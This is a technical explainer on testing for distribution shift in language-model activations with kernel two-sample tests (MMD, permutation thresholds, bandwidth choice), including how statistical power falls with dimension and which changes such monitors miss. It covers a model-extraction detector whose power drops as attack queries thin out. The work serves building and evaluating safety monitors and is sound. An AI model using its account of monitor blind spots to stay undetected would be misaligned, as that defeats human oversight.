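# Testing for distribution shift in high-dimensional model activations: statistical power and how to keep it

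## What a shift test on activations does

A distribution-shift test on activations is a statistical check for changes in what a neural network is processing. The operator of a language model records a batch of the model's internal states, the reference sample, during a period they trust. Later they record a recent batch, the monitored sample, and measure the distance between the two. If the distance is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the test raises an alarm. New users, a new kind of task, an attack, or an update to the model can each cause an alarm, and the test does not identify which one did. An alarm means only that the two batches probably came from different distributions, where a distribution determines how often each kind of internal state occurs.

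Statisticians call any such procedure a two-sample test, and good ones existed long before language models. But activations have thousands of coordinates, and the standard tests can need many more samples as the number of coordinates grows.

### From a prompt to one vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of computational blocks. Small models have about thirty blocks, and some large ones have eighty or more. Each block produces one vector per token, called an activation, which typically has several thousand coordinates (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*). Early blocks tend to hold low-level features of the text, while middle and late blocks tend to hold more abstract ones. In models that generate text, a token's activation depends only on that token and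 the ones before it.

A monitor can test activations, an embedding, a text feature or a model output, and "representation" here means whichever of these it tests. An embedding is a vector, as activations are, but it summarises a whole text and comes from a separate model trained for that purpose. A text feature, such as a word count, is computed from the text itself. For the same financial sentences, Hazenoot and colleagues computed activations from four language models, an embedding from a fifth, and the share of each sentence's tokens that appear on a sixteen-term list. They also recorded an output, the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the sentence concerns a given topic.

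A 200-token prompt produces 200 activation vectors at every block, but the test needs one vector per prompt. Pooling reduces them to one. The simplest rule keeps the last token's activation, which can serve as a summary because it is computed from the whole prompt. The main alternative averages over all tokens, which dilutes a signal present in only a few of them. A less common rule takes the largest value in each coordinate across tokens, which preserves brief signals but is more sensitive to outliers.

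*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on three open models by training a linear classifier to recognise 17 concepts in passages of text. The score was the probability that the classifier ranks a passage with the concept above one without it. The best rule, a hierarchical scheme built on windows of tokens, scored 0.780, and the last token scored 0.764. The gap between them was larger, from 0.042 to 0.113, on concepts that were neither very easy nor nearly impossible to recognise. No rule is best in every case. Hazenoot and colleagues, working with single sentences, found that the last token was best for one of their three topics and the coordinate-wise maximum was best for the other two. Both experiments used labels and looked for a known concept, which a shift test does not, so their rankings are only indirect evidence of which pooling rules are best for detecting shift.

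Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences on a given topic. With Llama-3.1-8B and environmental text, a score from averaged activations had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the number of on-topic sentences, compared with 0.70 for a score from the last token. Averaging therefore seems the better choice for detecting a gradual increase in some kind of content in prompts.

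The tester also has to choose a block, usually called a layer. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several models on 32 embedding tasks and found that some intermediate layer beat the final one in nearly every task. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Agarwal's selection procedure chose the middle of three candidate layers for two models but the deepest for Llama, so the middle layer is only a starting point. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) instead averages activations from the final layer, and uses the model's own activations to avoid depending on the biases of an external embedding model.

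### Testing a batch, and the two ways to be wrong

Many monitors score each prompt for how unusual it is and flag high scores. A shift test evaluates a batch of inputs together, so it can detect a change even when no single input looks odd. In model extraction, for example, an attacker queries a hosted model many times in order to train a copy of it, and the queries may be ordinary medical questions or passages resembling Wikipedia. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) therefore compared windows of 1,500 queries with past traffic, using embeddings of the queries. An alarm applies to the whole window and does not identify the attacker's queries. Such a test would also probably miss a single bizarre prompt among 1,500, though a per-input score might catch it.

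A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that both samples came from the same distribution. The test can make two errors: it can raise an alarm when the null hypothesis is true, or fail to raise one when it is false. The level, written α, is the false-alarm probability that the designer accepts in advance, often 0.05. Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm for a given change in distribution and a given sample size.

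The extraction detector's power fell quickly as attack queries made up less of each window. It flagged every window when they made up 25% of the queries, 93.7% of windows at 10%, and 59.0% at 5%, which is 75 queries out of 1,500. The threshold should have allowed a false alarm rate of about 5%, but the observed rate was 0.3%. This is probably because the detector averages each window's score over twenty reference batches, while the threshold comes from single comparisons, which vary more. The threshold is therefore stricter than planned, which reduces power somewhat.

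Power figures mean little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that raises alarms more readily will catch more real attacks but also flag more clean windows. In the same experiments, a rival method based on Mahalanobis distance (distance from the centre of normal traffic, scaled by its spread) caught 70.5% of the windows in which 5% of queries were attacks, but it also raised an alarm on 14.2% of clean windows.

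The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. The test raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below α. The chance that nothing has changed also depends on how common changes are, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that this chance is 3%.

### Measuring the distance between two samples

Comparing the averages of a single coordinate can miss a shift, because two distributions can have the same average but different spreads, or the same average and spread but different shapes. Kernel methods handle differences in average, spread and shape by using similarities between pairs of points.

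A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x−y‖²/(2γ²)), where ‖x−y‖ is the ordinary distance between x and y. The Gaussian kernel equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets the distance over which it falls.

At either extreme of the bandwidth γ, the result no longer depends on the data, because every point resembles only itself when γ is tiny and all points look alike when γ is huge. The median heuristic picks a value in between by setting γ to the median distance between pairs of points in the combined samples. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012), the standard reference for these methods, uses the heuristic and describes it as a compromise between the extremes. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, Jitkrittum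 and Kanagawa, 2017) says its origin is unclear. Some authors halve the median squared distance before taking the square root and others don't, so two programs that both use "the median heuristic" can have bandwidths that differ by a factor of √2.

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, turns these similarities into a distance between distributions. The squared MMD between the reference distribution P and the monitored distribution Q is the average similarity of two independent points from P, plus the average similarity of two independent points from Q, minus twice the average similarity of a point from P and a point from Q. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. Equivalently, MMD is the largest difference in average value between P and Q for any function in a certain class of smooth functions, which explains its name.

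For some kernels the converse also holds, and MMD is zero only if P and Q are identical. Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016), in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*, call such kernels characteristic. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but a polynomial kernel of degree two is not, because it cannot separate distributions that share a mean and variance but differ in how heavy their tails are. This guarantee applies to the exact distributions, whereas a monitor has only samples.

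From a reference sample x₁, …, xₙ and a monitored sample y₁, …, yₙ, the estimate is:

MMD²ᵤ = 1/(n(n−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/n² · Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity between points in the reference sample. The sum skips i = j because a point's similarity with itself is always 1 and would inflate the average. The second term is the same average for the monitored sample. The third term subtracts twice the average similarity between the two samples, taken over all n² cross pairs. The subscript u stands for unbiased, which means that over many repetitions the estimate averages out to the true squared MMD. When the true value is zero, some estimates have to fall below zero for the average to be zero, so negative estimates are normal even though a squared distance cannot be negative.

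Some papers, such as *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020), leave out the cross pairs k(xᵢ, yᵢ) with matching indices. This simplifies the analysis and makes little difference in samples of realistic size.

### Finding the threshold by reshuffling

An MMD estimate of 0.01 means nothing by itself. Whether it is large depends on the kernel, the sample size and the data. The permutation test finds out by using the data as their own yardstick:

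1. Compute the estimate for the two samples as they are.
2. Pool all 2n points, deal them at random into two new groups of n, and compute the estimate again.
3. Repeat the second step m times, and count the number b of reshuffles whose estimate is at least as large as the original.
4. Compute the p-value (b+1)/(m+1), and raise an alarm if it is at or below α.

If both samples came from the same distribution, the labels "reference" and "monitored" carry no information, and the real arrangement is equivalent to a random reshuffle. It therefore ranks in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) proves this for randomly drawn reshuffles, provided that the original arrangement counts as one of them. The guarantee holds at any sample size and any number of coordinates, but it requires the points to be interchangeable when nothing has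 changed. This can fail when, for example, many prompts come from one conversation.

The two added ones in the formula represent the original arrangement. Phipson and Smyth (2010) calculated in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that, with 20 reshuffles and α = 0.05, a test that leaves them out and uses b/m raises false alarms 9.5% of the time, nearly double the intended rate. Such a test can also report a p-value of exactly zero, which is impossible for a permutation test that goes through every arrangement.

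The similarities between points do not depend on the labels, so the test computes them once for all pairs (about 4.5 million for two samples of 1,500) and reuses them for every reshuffle.

Setting the threshold by resampling the pooled data can make the test far more sensitive than using a cruder threshold. Gretton and colleagues also derived a threshold from a bound that holds for every distribution. They tried it on brain recordings with 63 coordinates, in samples of 4,000, where the two conditions did differ. With the same MMD estimate, the test detected the difference in all 100 repetitions using the resampling threshold and in none using the bound-based one.

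### Three points against three

The whole procedure is short enough to write out when the samples are tiny. Suppose each representation is a single number, the reference sample is 0, 1, 2, and the monitored sample is 3, 4, 5, so the samples do not overlap.

Six points make fifteen pairs: five at distance 1, four at distance 2, three at distance 3, two at distance 4 and one at distance 5. The median is the eighth smallest distance, which is 2, so the median heuristic gives γ = 2, and the kernel for two points at distance d is exp(−d²/8). Its values for distances 1 to 5 are 0.8825, 0.6065, 0.3247, 0.1353 and 0.0439.

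Within the reference sample, two pairs lie at distance 1 and one at distance 2, so the average similarity is (0.8825 + 0.8825 + 0.6065)/3 = 0.7905. The monitored sample has the same spacing and the same average. Across the samples there are nine pairs, with similarities that add up to 3.3841, an average of 0.3760. The estimate is

0.7905 + 0.7905 − 2 × 0.3760 = 0.8290.

There are 20 ways to label three of the six points "reference". Swapping the two groups leaves the estimate unchanged, so only ten arrangements are distinct, and we can list them all. The bandwidth is 2 for every arrangement because relabeling doesn't change the pooled points.

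| One group | Other group | Estimate of MMD² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.829 (the real samples) |
| 0, 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5 | 0.209 |
| 0, 1, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.101 |
| 0, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.101 |
| 0, 1, 4 | 2, 3, 5 | −0.053 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 | −0.053 |
| 0, 2, 5 | 1, 3, 4 | −0.257 |
| 0, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 4 | −0.257 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5 | −0.308 |
| 0, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 | −0.314 |

The ten estimates add up to zero, apart from rounding, as expected for an unbiased estimate when the labels carry no information. The real arrangement gives the largest estimate, 0.829, by a wide margin. It is the only one of the ten to reach that value, so the p-value is 1/10.

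At α = 0.05 the test raises no alarm, and it could not with any other data, because the smallest possible p-value with three points per sample is 0.1. The test therefore controls false alarms but has zero power against any change. Adding a fourth point to each sample raises the number of distinct arrangements to 35 and lowers the smallest p-value to about 0.029, which makes an alarm possible.

### Silence, and the limits of any test

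The three-point test is an extreme case of a general problem. Reshuffling controls the false-alarm rate more or less automatically, as long as the points are interchangeable, but nothing ensures power in the same way. If a monitor raises no alarms for a month, the system may not have changed, or the test may have failed to detect the changes that occurred. The monitor's output is the same in both cases. People can identify a false alarm by investigating it and finding nothing, but a missed change leaves no trace in the monitor's record.

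Gretton and colleagues show by construction that no test has high power against every possible change at a fixed sample size. Their construction draws m² points from the reference distribution P and defines Q as the distribution that picks one of those stored points at random each time. Q differs from P because it can only produce the stored points. But if a monitored sample of m points from Q contains no stored point twice, it is distributed exactly like m fresh draws from P, and no test can tell the two apart. The chance of no repeats is about 0.61 when m is large (the paper gives a lower bound of 0.63, which is slightly too high).

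In the 61% of cases without repeats, a test at level 0.05 raises an alarm at most 5% of the time. Even if it catches all of the remaining 39%, its power, averaged over the possible stocks, is at most about 0.42. For a monitor that examines 1,500 prompts at a time, the same limit applies when the stream shifts to replaying prompts from a bank of 2.25 million. A larger bank lowers this limit towards 0.05, the power of a monitor that ignores the data and raises alarms at random 5% of the time.

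The argument applies to every two-sample test, regardless of its kernel or how the designer chose that kernel. A test can have high power only against some changes, and achieving it requires an assumption about what those changes look like. A claim that a monitor has 90% power is incomplete unless it specifies the change, the significance level and the sample size.

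## Why power falls as the number of coordinates grows

No test has high power against every change, so the effect of dimension is easiest to see with one simple kind, the mean shift, in which the whole distribution moves without changing shape. Here δ is the difference between the two means, σ is the standard deviation of each coordinate, and Ψ = ‖δ‖/σ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Unless noted otherwise, both distributions below are Gaussian, with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. Real activations are less regular, but this case allows exact calculation.

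### Estimating MMD and testing it

For some years many researchers mistakenly believed that kernel tests work well in any number of dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) traced this belief partly to confusing estimation with testing.

The power of an MMD test can fall as the number of coordinates d grows, even though the error bound on the MMD estimate does not depend on d. For two samples of size n and a kernel whose largest value is 1, the error in the squared MMD is at most (4/√n)(1 + ln(2/η)) with probability at least 1 − η, whether there are 10 coordinates or 4,096.

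But the bound is loose compared with the quantity being estimated. With 1,500 points per sample and 95% confidence, it allows an error of about 0.48, while a mean shift of one standard deviation in 4,096 coordinates can produce a squared MMD of less than 0.0001, as calculated below. An estimator that always returned zero would easily satisfy the bound and never detect a shift.

MMD can be estimated equally accurately in every dimension, but deciding whether it is zero gets harder as the dimension grows. For the mean of a Gaussian, estimation is harder than testing whether the mean is zero, because the estimate has to get every coordinate right and the test only has to give a yes or no. This familiar example probably encouraged the mistaken belief that testing is always easier than estimation.

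### What counts as the same change in more dimensions

Whether power falls with dimension also depends on how the change grows with dimension. Suppose the reference distribution has mean 0 in one dimension and the monitored distribution has mean 1. In d dimensions, the monitored mean could be (1, 0, …, 0), so only one coordinate moves, or (1, 1, …, 1), so all of them do.

Published simulations had shifted either every coordinate or only one, without giving a reason. According to Reddi and colleagues, Gretton and colleagues shifted every coordinate in a 2012 paper and found that power changed only slowly as dimension grew. In another 2012 paper, Gretton and a different group of co-authors shifted one coordinate and found that power dropped fast. A simulation can show almost any trend, depending on how its author chooses to make the shift grow with dimension.

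Reddi and colleagues proposed holding the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence constant as coordinates are added, and called such changes "fair" alternatives. The KL divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio of the true distribution to the other, per observation drawn from the true one. For the Gaussians here it equals Ψ²/2. With σ = 1 and the mean at (1, 0, …, 0), it is 1/2 for any number of coordinates d. With the mean at (1, 1, …, 1), it is d/2, so each new coordinate adds evidence and the problem gets easier.

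They then simulated the fair version, using a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth γ = d^a for a from 0 to 1. Power fell as d grew for every bandwidth. The median heuristic, which here gives a bandwidth proportional to √d, had the highest power. Removing the bias from the MMD estimate made no visible difference.

Whether holding KL divergence constant makes the comparison fair is debatable. For these Gaussians, it keeps the problem equally hard for someone who knows both distributions and only has to say which one produced the data. That person knows the direction of the shift, and a monitor usually doesn't. Some of the lost power might therefore come from not knowing the direction, which would affect every test, and the simulations alone cannot separate this from a weakness of kernels.

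### How fast MMD shrinks

The squared MMD for a mean shift has an exact formula. Take the kernel exp(−‖x−y‖²/(2γ²)) and two independent points from the same distribution. Each coordinate of their difference is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2σ². The kernel is a product over coordinates, so the average similarity is a product of d identical factors:

average similarity within a distribution = (1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(−d/2).

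For one point from each distribution, the differences centre on δ instead of 0. This multiplies the average similarity by exp(−‖δ‖²/(2γ² + 4σ²)). Adding the two within-distribution averages and subtracting twice the average between distributions gives

MMD² = 2(1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(−d/2) · [1 − exp(−‖δ‖²/(2γ² + 4σ²))].

If the shift is small compared with the distances between points, 1 − exp(−u) is close to u, and the formula becomes

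MMD² ≈ ‖δ‖² / (γ²(1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(d/2+1)).

Reddi and colleagues give the same approximation, but they print the kernel without the factor of 2 in its exponent. For the kernel as printed, γ²/2 should replace γ² throughout. The cases below follow from the formula above, and some of their constants and exponents differ from the paper's.

If the bandwidth γ stays at σ while d grows, the denominator is σ²·3^(d/2+1), so every two additional coordinates divide the squared MMD by three. The squared MMD also falls faster than polynomially in d when the bandwidth grows more slowly than √d.

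**Median bandwidth.** When the shift is modest, the average squared distance between two points is about 2σ²d, so the median heuristic sets γ ≈ σ√(2d). The power of (1 + 1/d) in the denominator then tends to √e, and MMD² ≈ 0.30Ψ²/d. This is only 18% below the largest possible value, about 0.37Ψ²/d, which occurs at γ = σ√d. Some versions of the heuristic halve the median squared distance, which gives approximately this optimal bandwidth.

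When the bandwidth γ is much larger than σ√d, the factor in brackets is close to 1, so MMD² ≈ ‖δ‖²/γ². For example, if γ = σd, MMD² falls as 1/d².

For σ = 1 and a shift of length 1, the approximation gives these values:

| Bandwidth γ | MMD² at d = 10 | MMD² at d = 4,096 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0014 | about 10⁻⁹⁷⁸ |
| √d | 0.033 | 0.000090 |
| √(2d), the median heuristic | 0.028 | 0.000074 |
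| d | 0.0089 | 0.00000006 |

The calculation assumes spherical Gaussians, but one of its predictions roughly holds on real data. At the median bandwidth, it predicts that the ratio of MMD² to ‖δ‖²/γ² will be about 0.61. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, measured this ratio on embeddings of fifteen pairs of music collections and found values from 0.64 to 0.67.

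### When the median heuristic measures the wrong distance

Reddi and colleagues also tried Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussians. They used the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x−y‖₁/γ), where ‖x−y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. Power again fell with dimension at every bandwidth, but this time bandwidths of d and d² gave higher power than the median heuristic.

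The heuristic set the kernel's bandwidth to the median Euclidean distance, which grows as √d, but the kernel uses the sum of absolute differences, which grows as d. As d increases, the bandwidth therefore becomes too small, and the squared MMD shrinks exponentially in √d. For Laplace distributions of scale 1 in 4,096 coordinates, with a shift of length 1, the median Euclidean distance is about 128, and using it as the bandwidth gives a squared MMD of about 7 × 10⁻²⁴. Using the median sum of absolute differences, about 6,144, gives about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

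So the problem seems to be a mismatch between the distance used to compute the median and the distance in the kernel, more than a failure of the median heuristic. Anyone who uses a Laplace kernel of this kind should compute the median with the kernel's distance.

### The noise shrinks too

Power depends on the size of MMD² relative to the random variation in its estimate, so the small values in the table above don't by themselves mean that the test has lost power. If we multiply every similarity by one thousandth, the estimate of MMD² becomes a thousand times smaller, but so does the estimate for every reshuffle in the permutation test, and the p-value doesn't change.

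Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014), in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, calculated both quantities. They studied a cheaper form of MMD that uses each point only once, so that its cost grows in proportion to n instead of n². Each term in that statistic has an expected value of MMD², and the ratio of this value to the term's standard deviation is about

Ψ² / (2√(d + Ψ²)).

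The bandwidth γ cancels out of the signal-to-noise ratio that determines power, because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, provided that γ grows at least as fast as √d. In the paper's numerical checks for Ψ = 1, the ratio fell as 1/√d for all three bandwidths tested (√d, d^0.75 and d). Between 10 and 4,096 coordinates, the squared MMD at the median bandwidth falls by a factor of about 380, while the ratio falls by a factor of about 19.

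In high dimension, nearly all pairs of points are about equally far apart. The squared distance between two points has mean 2σ²d and standard deviation σ²√(8d), which at d = 4,096 is only 2.2% of the mean. Over such a narrow range, the function that converts distances into similarities is almost a straight line. Its slope scales signal and noise equally, so it doesn't affect the test's decision.

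This argument fails when the bandwidth is very small, because the curve is then steep and strongly bent even over a narrow range. The exponent in the kernel has a standard deviation of σ²√(2d)/γ². In 4,096 coordinates, this is about 0.01 at the median bandwidth but about 90 at γ = σ, where the few closest pairs outweigh all the others and most of the data has little effect on the result.

Real embeddings behave similarly. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski shifted the mean of three kinds of music and audio embedding, with 128, 768 and 2,048 coordinates, and ran a permutation test on 780 points per sample. The test detected the shift in all 20 runs at every multiple of the median squared distance they tried for γ² from 0.05 to 2. At 0.02 it detected the shift in between 4 and 16 of the 20 runs, and at 0.01 in at most 4.

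All the bandwidths in this wide range detected the shift perfectly, but they may still differ in power against a weaker one. This shift was a tenth of the cloud's overall radius, which is easy to detect with 780 points in a space of this size. The failures at the narrow end are more informative, because a bandwidth that misses an easy shift will probably miss a hard one too.

### A formula for power

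The statistic that takes less compute is convenient to analyse but makes less efficient use of the data. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi et al., 2015) derives the power of the full MMD test, which compares all pairs of points.

Where the kernel is nearly linear, the MMD estimate approximates an estimate of ‖δ‖², up to a constant factor. We can compute such an estimate directly by taking the squared length of the difference between the two sample means and subtracting its expected value under noise alone. Each coordinate of that difference has variance 2σ²/n. If the distribution has not shifted, the squared length is a sum of d squared noise terms, with mean 2σ²d/n and standard deviation σ²√(8d)/n.

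Subtracting the mean leaves the fluctuation around it, which grows as √d because each coordinate adds a little noise whether or not it has shifted. The signal is still ‖δ‖², so the signal-to-noise ratio is nΨ²/√(8d).

For weak signals, the power of the test is therefore approximately

Φ(−z_α + nΨ²/√(8d)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and z_α is the value it exceeds with probability α, which is 1.645 for α = 0.05. If Ψ = 0, the formula gives α, as it should. To keep the power constant as d grows, nΨ² must grow in proportion to √d, so detecting the same shift with four times as many coordinates takes twice as many samples.

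"Weak" means that nΨ² is small compared with d. For stronger signals the noise has a second part, which comes from variation along the direction of the shift, and the full formula is

Φ( (nΨ²/√8 − z_α√d) / √(d + nΨ²) ).

Once nΨ² is far above d, this approaches Φ(√n·Ψ/√8) and dimension stops mattering, although by then the power is already close to 1.

Suppose each sample has 500 points and the shift has a total length of half a standard deviation (Ψ = 0.5), regardless of the number of coordinates. At α = 0.05, the full formula gives a power of nearly 100% with 10 coordinates, 97% with 100, 41% with 1,000 and 17% with 4,096.

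The statistic that takes less compute loses power faster, because its n must grow in proportion to d rather than √d. In one set of simulations, Ramdas and colleagues set n = d, held Ψ at 1, and increased d from 40 to 200. The formulas predict that the full test's power rises from about 66% to 99% while the lower-compute test's stays at about 10%. In the simulations, the full test's power also rose and the lower-compute test's stayed flat.

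### The same power as simpler tests

The 2015 paper also compares MMD with two other tests. One is a mean-difference test designed for high dimension, which uses the estimate of ‖δ‖² described above. The other uses the energy distance, which replaces similarities with ordinary distances. It is twice the average distance between points in different samples, minus the average distance within each sample. In the limit of large n and d, all three tests have the same power against mean shifts, so MMD and the energy distance can detect other kinds of change without losing power against mean shifts.

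The median heuristic is the most popular way to set the bandwidth, but their proof covers only bandwidths that grow faster than the one it chooses. For the energy distance, the proof covers only a modified version with a similar adjustable scale. The paper's evidence for the median bandwidth and the ordinary energy distance comes from simulations with Gaussian, Laplace, beta and mixture distributions, in which the power curves of the three tests coincided.

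Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, found that when only the means differ, neither the kernel nor the bandwidth affects the limiting power, provided the bandwidth is of the same order as the median heuristic's. Their exact power formula requires the number of samples to grow more slowly than the number of coordinates. In simulations with 800 coordinates and between about 28 and 570 points per sample, the power they observed matched the formula.

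All these formulas also assume that the MMD estimate follows a normal distribution when n and d are both large, which is not guaranteed. *A High-dimensional Convergence Theorem for U-statistics with Applications to Kernel-based Testing* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that averages over pairs of points, such as the MMD estimate, can instead have a skewed limiting distribution with a larger variance. A permutation test would then still keep its false-alarm rate, but its power could differ from the predicted value.

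When the variances are unequal, √Tr(Σ²) replaces σ²√d in the formula, where Σ is the covariance matrix and Tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions of the data. A few high-variance directions can make up most of this sum. The noise then behaves as if there were fewer coordinates, but a shift along a low-variance direction must still be large enough to stand out from the noise in the high-variance ones.

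### What no test can avoid

Ramdas and colleagues proved a lower bound that shows how good these three equally powerful tests are for Gaussian data with equal, uncorrelated noise. If the length of the shift is known but its direction is not, the most power that any test at level α can guarantee is given by the full formula above, including the constants.

The proof reduces the data to the difference between the two sample means, rescaled so that each coordinate has variance 1. If the shift could be in any direction, rotating this vector should not change the decision, so the test should depend only on the vector's length. Without a shift, the squared length follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of d squared standard normal variables. A mean shift increases the average squared length by nΨ²/2. The formula already given is for the power of a test based on this length.

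The guarantee is for the worst-case direction. A test can gain power against shifts in some directions by concentrating on them, but it loses power against shifts in others.

If we know the direction of δ, we can project every point onto it. The data become one-dimensional, and the power is Φ(−z_α + Ψ√(n/2)), which doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. In the example with 500 points per sample and Ψ = 0.5, the power is above 99.9% whether there are 10 coordinates or 4,096. The test that doesn't use the direction has a power of 17% in 4,096 coordinates, and the lower bound implies that no other test could guarantee noticeably more without using it.

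### Do kernel tests fail in high dimension?

The 2014 simulations correctly showed that power falls as dimension grows, and that MMD is not exempt. But for mean shifts with equal, uncorrelated noise, no other test would have done better in the worst case, provided MMD's bandwidth is not too small, so "failure" is a misleading word for the decline. Holding KL divergence constant keeps the shift equally easy to detect for a test that knows its direction. The monitor doesn't know the direction, and this accounts for most of its loss of power.

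The lower bound does not cover noise with unequal variances, where rescaling the coordinates before testing can help. It also does not apply if the designer knows something about δ, such as that it lies within a small set of directions or affects only a few coordinates.

A wider layer can also make detection easier. The √d rule assumes that Ψ stays fixed, but if a change moves every coordinate by the same fraction of its standard deviation, Ψ² grows in proportion to d and the number of samples needed falls as 1/√d. This holds only if the extra coordinates have independent noise, because a coordinate that copies another adds no evidence. In a particular model, a given change in prompts may behave more like (1, 0, …, 0), which moves a single coordinate, or more like (1, 1, …, 1), which moves all of them equally. Anyone designing a monitor should measure which is closer on examples of the changes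 they care about.

Fine-tuning a Gaussian kernel's bandwidth therefore helps little with detecting mean shifts, and the median heuristic is a reasonable default. This is because the kernel is nearly linear over the distances in the data, which makes MMD behave like a mean-difference test. For the same reason, MMD with such a kernel is poor at detecting changes that leave the mean unchanged.

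## Which kinds of change a fixed kernel can detect

MMD with a Gaussian kernel detects every difference between two distributions given unlimited data, but with a few thousand points in thousands of coordinates, it mostly detects differences in the mean and overall spread. Other differences also contribute to MMD, but their contribution can be much smaller than the noise. Its size depends on how much the kernel curves over the range of distances between data points.

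### Expanding the kernel around a typical distance

If the coordinates are independent, the squared distance between two points grows in proportion to the dimension d, but its standard deviation grows only as √d, so nearly all pairs are about equally far apart when d is large.

Yan and Zhang use this fact to expand the kernel in a Taylor series. Write the kernel as a function f of the squared distance divided by d. Let τ be the typical value of that quantity, and let u be the amount by which a particular pair deviates from it. Then

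k(x, y) = f(τ) + f′(τ)·u + ½f″(τ)·u² + …

With 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, τ is 2 and u has a standard deviation of about 0.044. If the bandwidth is proportional to √d, as it is with the median heuristic, the derivatives of f stay the same size as d grows, so each term is much smaller than the one before.

When MMD combines these similarities, the constant terms f(τ) depend only on the typical squared distances between points. For two points from the same distribution, this distance is twice the distribution's total variance. For points from different distributions, it is the sum of the two total variances plus ‖δ‖². With the Gaussian kernel, the constant terms cancel if and only if the two distributions have the same mean and the same total variance.

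The linear terms average to zero, so they add only noise. With N points across both samples, this noise is of order 1/(N√d).

The quadratic terms detect changes in covariance. If the means and total variances match, these terms contribute 2f″(τ)·‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖²/d², where Σ_P and Σ_Q are the two covariance matrices and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If no direction has a very large variance, this contribution is at most of order 1/d and the signal-to-noise ratio is at most of order N/√d, so N has to grow at least as fast as √d for the test to detect a change in covariance.

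### How many samples each moment needs

The mean and covariance are the first two moments of a distribution. The third moments describe asymmetry, and the fourth describe how heavy the tails are. If all lower moments match, a difference in the third or fourth moments contributes at most about 1/d² to the squared MMD, and a difference in the fifth or sixth at most about 1/d⁴. The noise remains of order 1/(N√d), which gives the rates that Yan and Zhang derive:

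| If N grows more slowly than | MMD detects only differences in | Value of this rate at d = 4,096 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| √d | means and total variance | 64 |
| d^(3/2) | means and covariances | about 262,000 |
| d^(7/2) | the first four moments | about 4.4 trillion |

In general, for k ≥ 2, if N grows more slowly than d^(2k−5/2), the test detects differences only in the first 2(k−1) moments.

These rates describe what happens as N and d increase together. They leave out constants that depend on the size of the change, so they can't be used as cut-offs. Suppose that half of 4,096 independent coordinates gain 50% in variance and the other half lose 50%, so that the mean and total variance stay the same. With 1,500 points per sample, N is 3,000, far above √d = 64. But at α = 0.05 and the median bandwidth, the power formula in the same paper gives a power of only 13%. Reaching 90% power takes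 about 8,700 points per sample.

In one of their simulations, each of 50 coordinates followed a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 in one sample, and a Poisson distribution with the same mean and variance in the other. Poisson values are whole numbers, so anyone looking at a single coordinate could tell the samples apart. But MMD's power was close to the false-alarm rate when the samples were small compared with 50^(3/2), which is about 350.

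### Narrower kernels detect more changes in covariance

The bandwidth γ hardly affects power against mean shifts, but it strongly affects power against changes in covariance, because the signal then comes from the kernel's curvature and the noise from its slope. The signal-to-noise ratio for covariance changes is proportional to f″(τ)/|f′(τ)|, which for a Gaussian kernel is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples the ratio.

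In the example with 1,500 points per sample, the formula gives these values:

| Bandwidth γ | Power against the change in variances |
| --- | --- |
| 91 (the median heuristic) | 13% |
| 64 | 26% |
| 45 | 64% |
| 32 | 99% |

All four bandwidths have practically the same power against a mean shift, so in this idealised case a kernel about a third as wide as the median distance detects much more without losing that power. Narrowing the kernel further can't help indefinitely, because the series is a poor approximation for very narrow kernels.

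Yan and Zhang confirmed the trend in simulations with 800 coordinates. Power against a change in correlations rose as they reduced the bandwidth. They also compared kernels at a fixed bandwidth, √(d/2) in the notation used here. The Gaussian kernel had the highest power and the energy distance the lowest. The ratio of curvature to slope was 1 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.25 for the energy distance, so the energy distance needs about four times as many samples to detect the same change in covariance.

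### Comparing a few coordinates at a time

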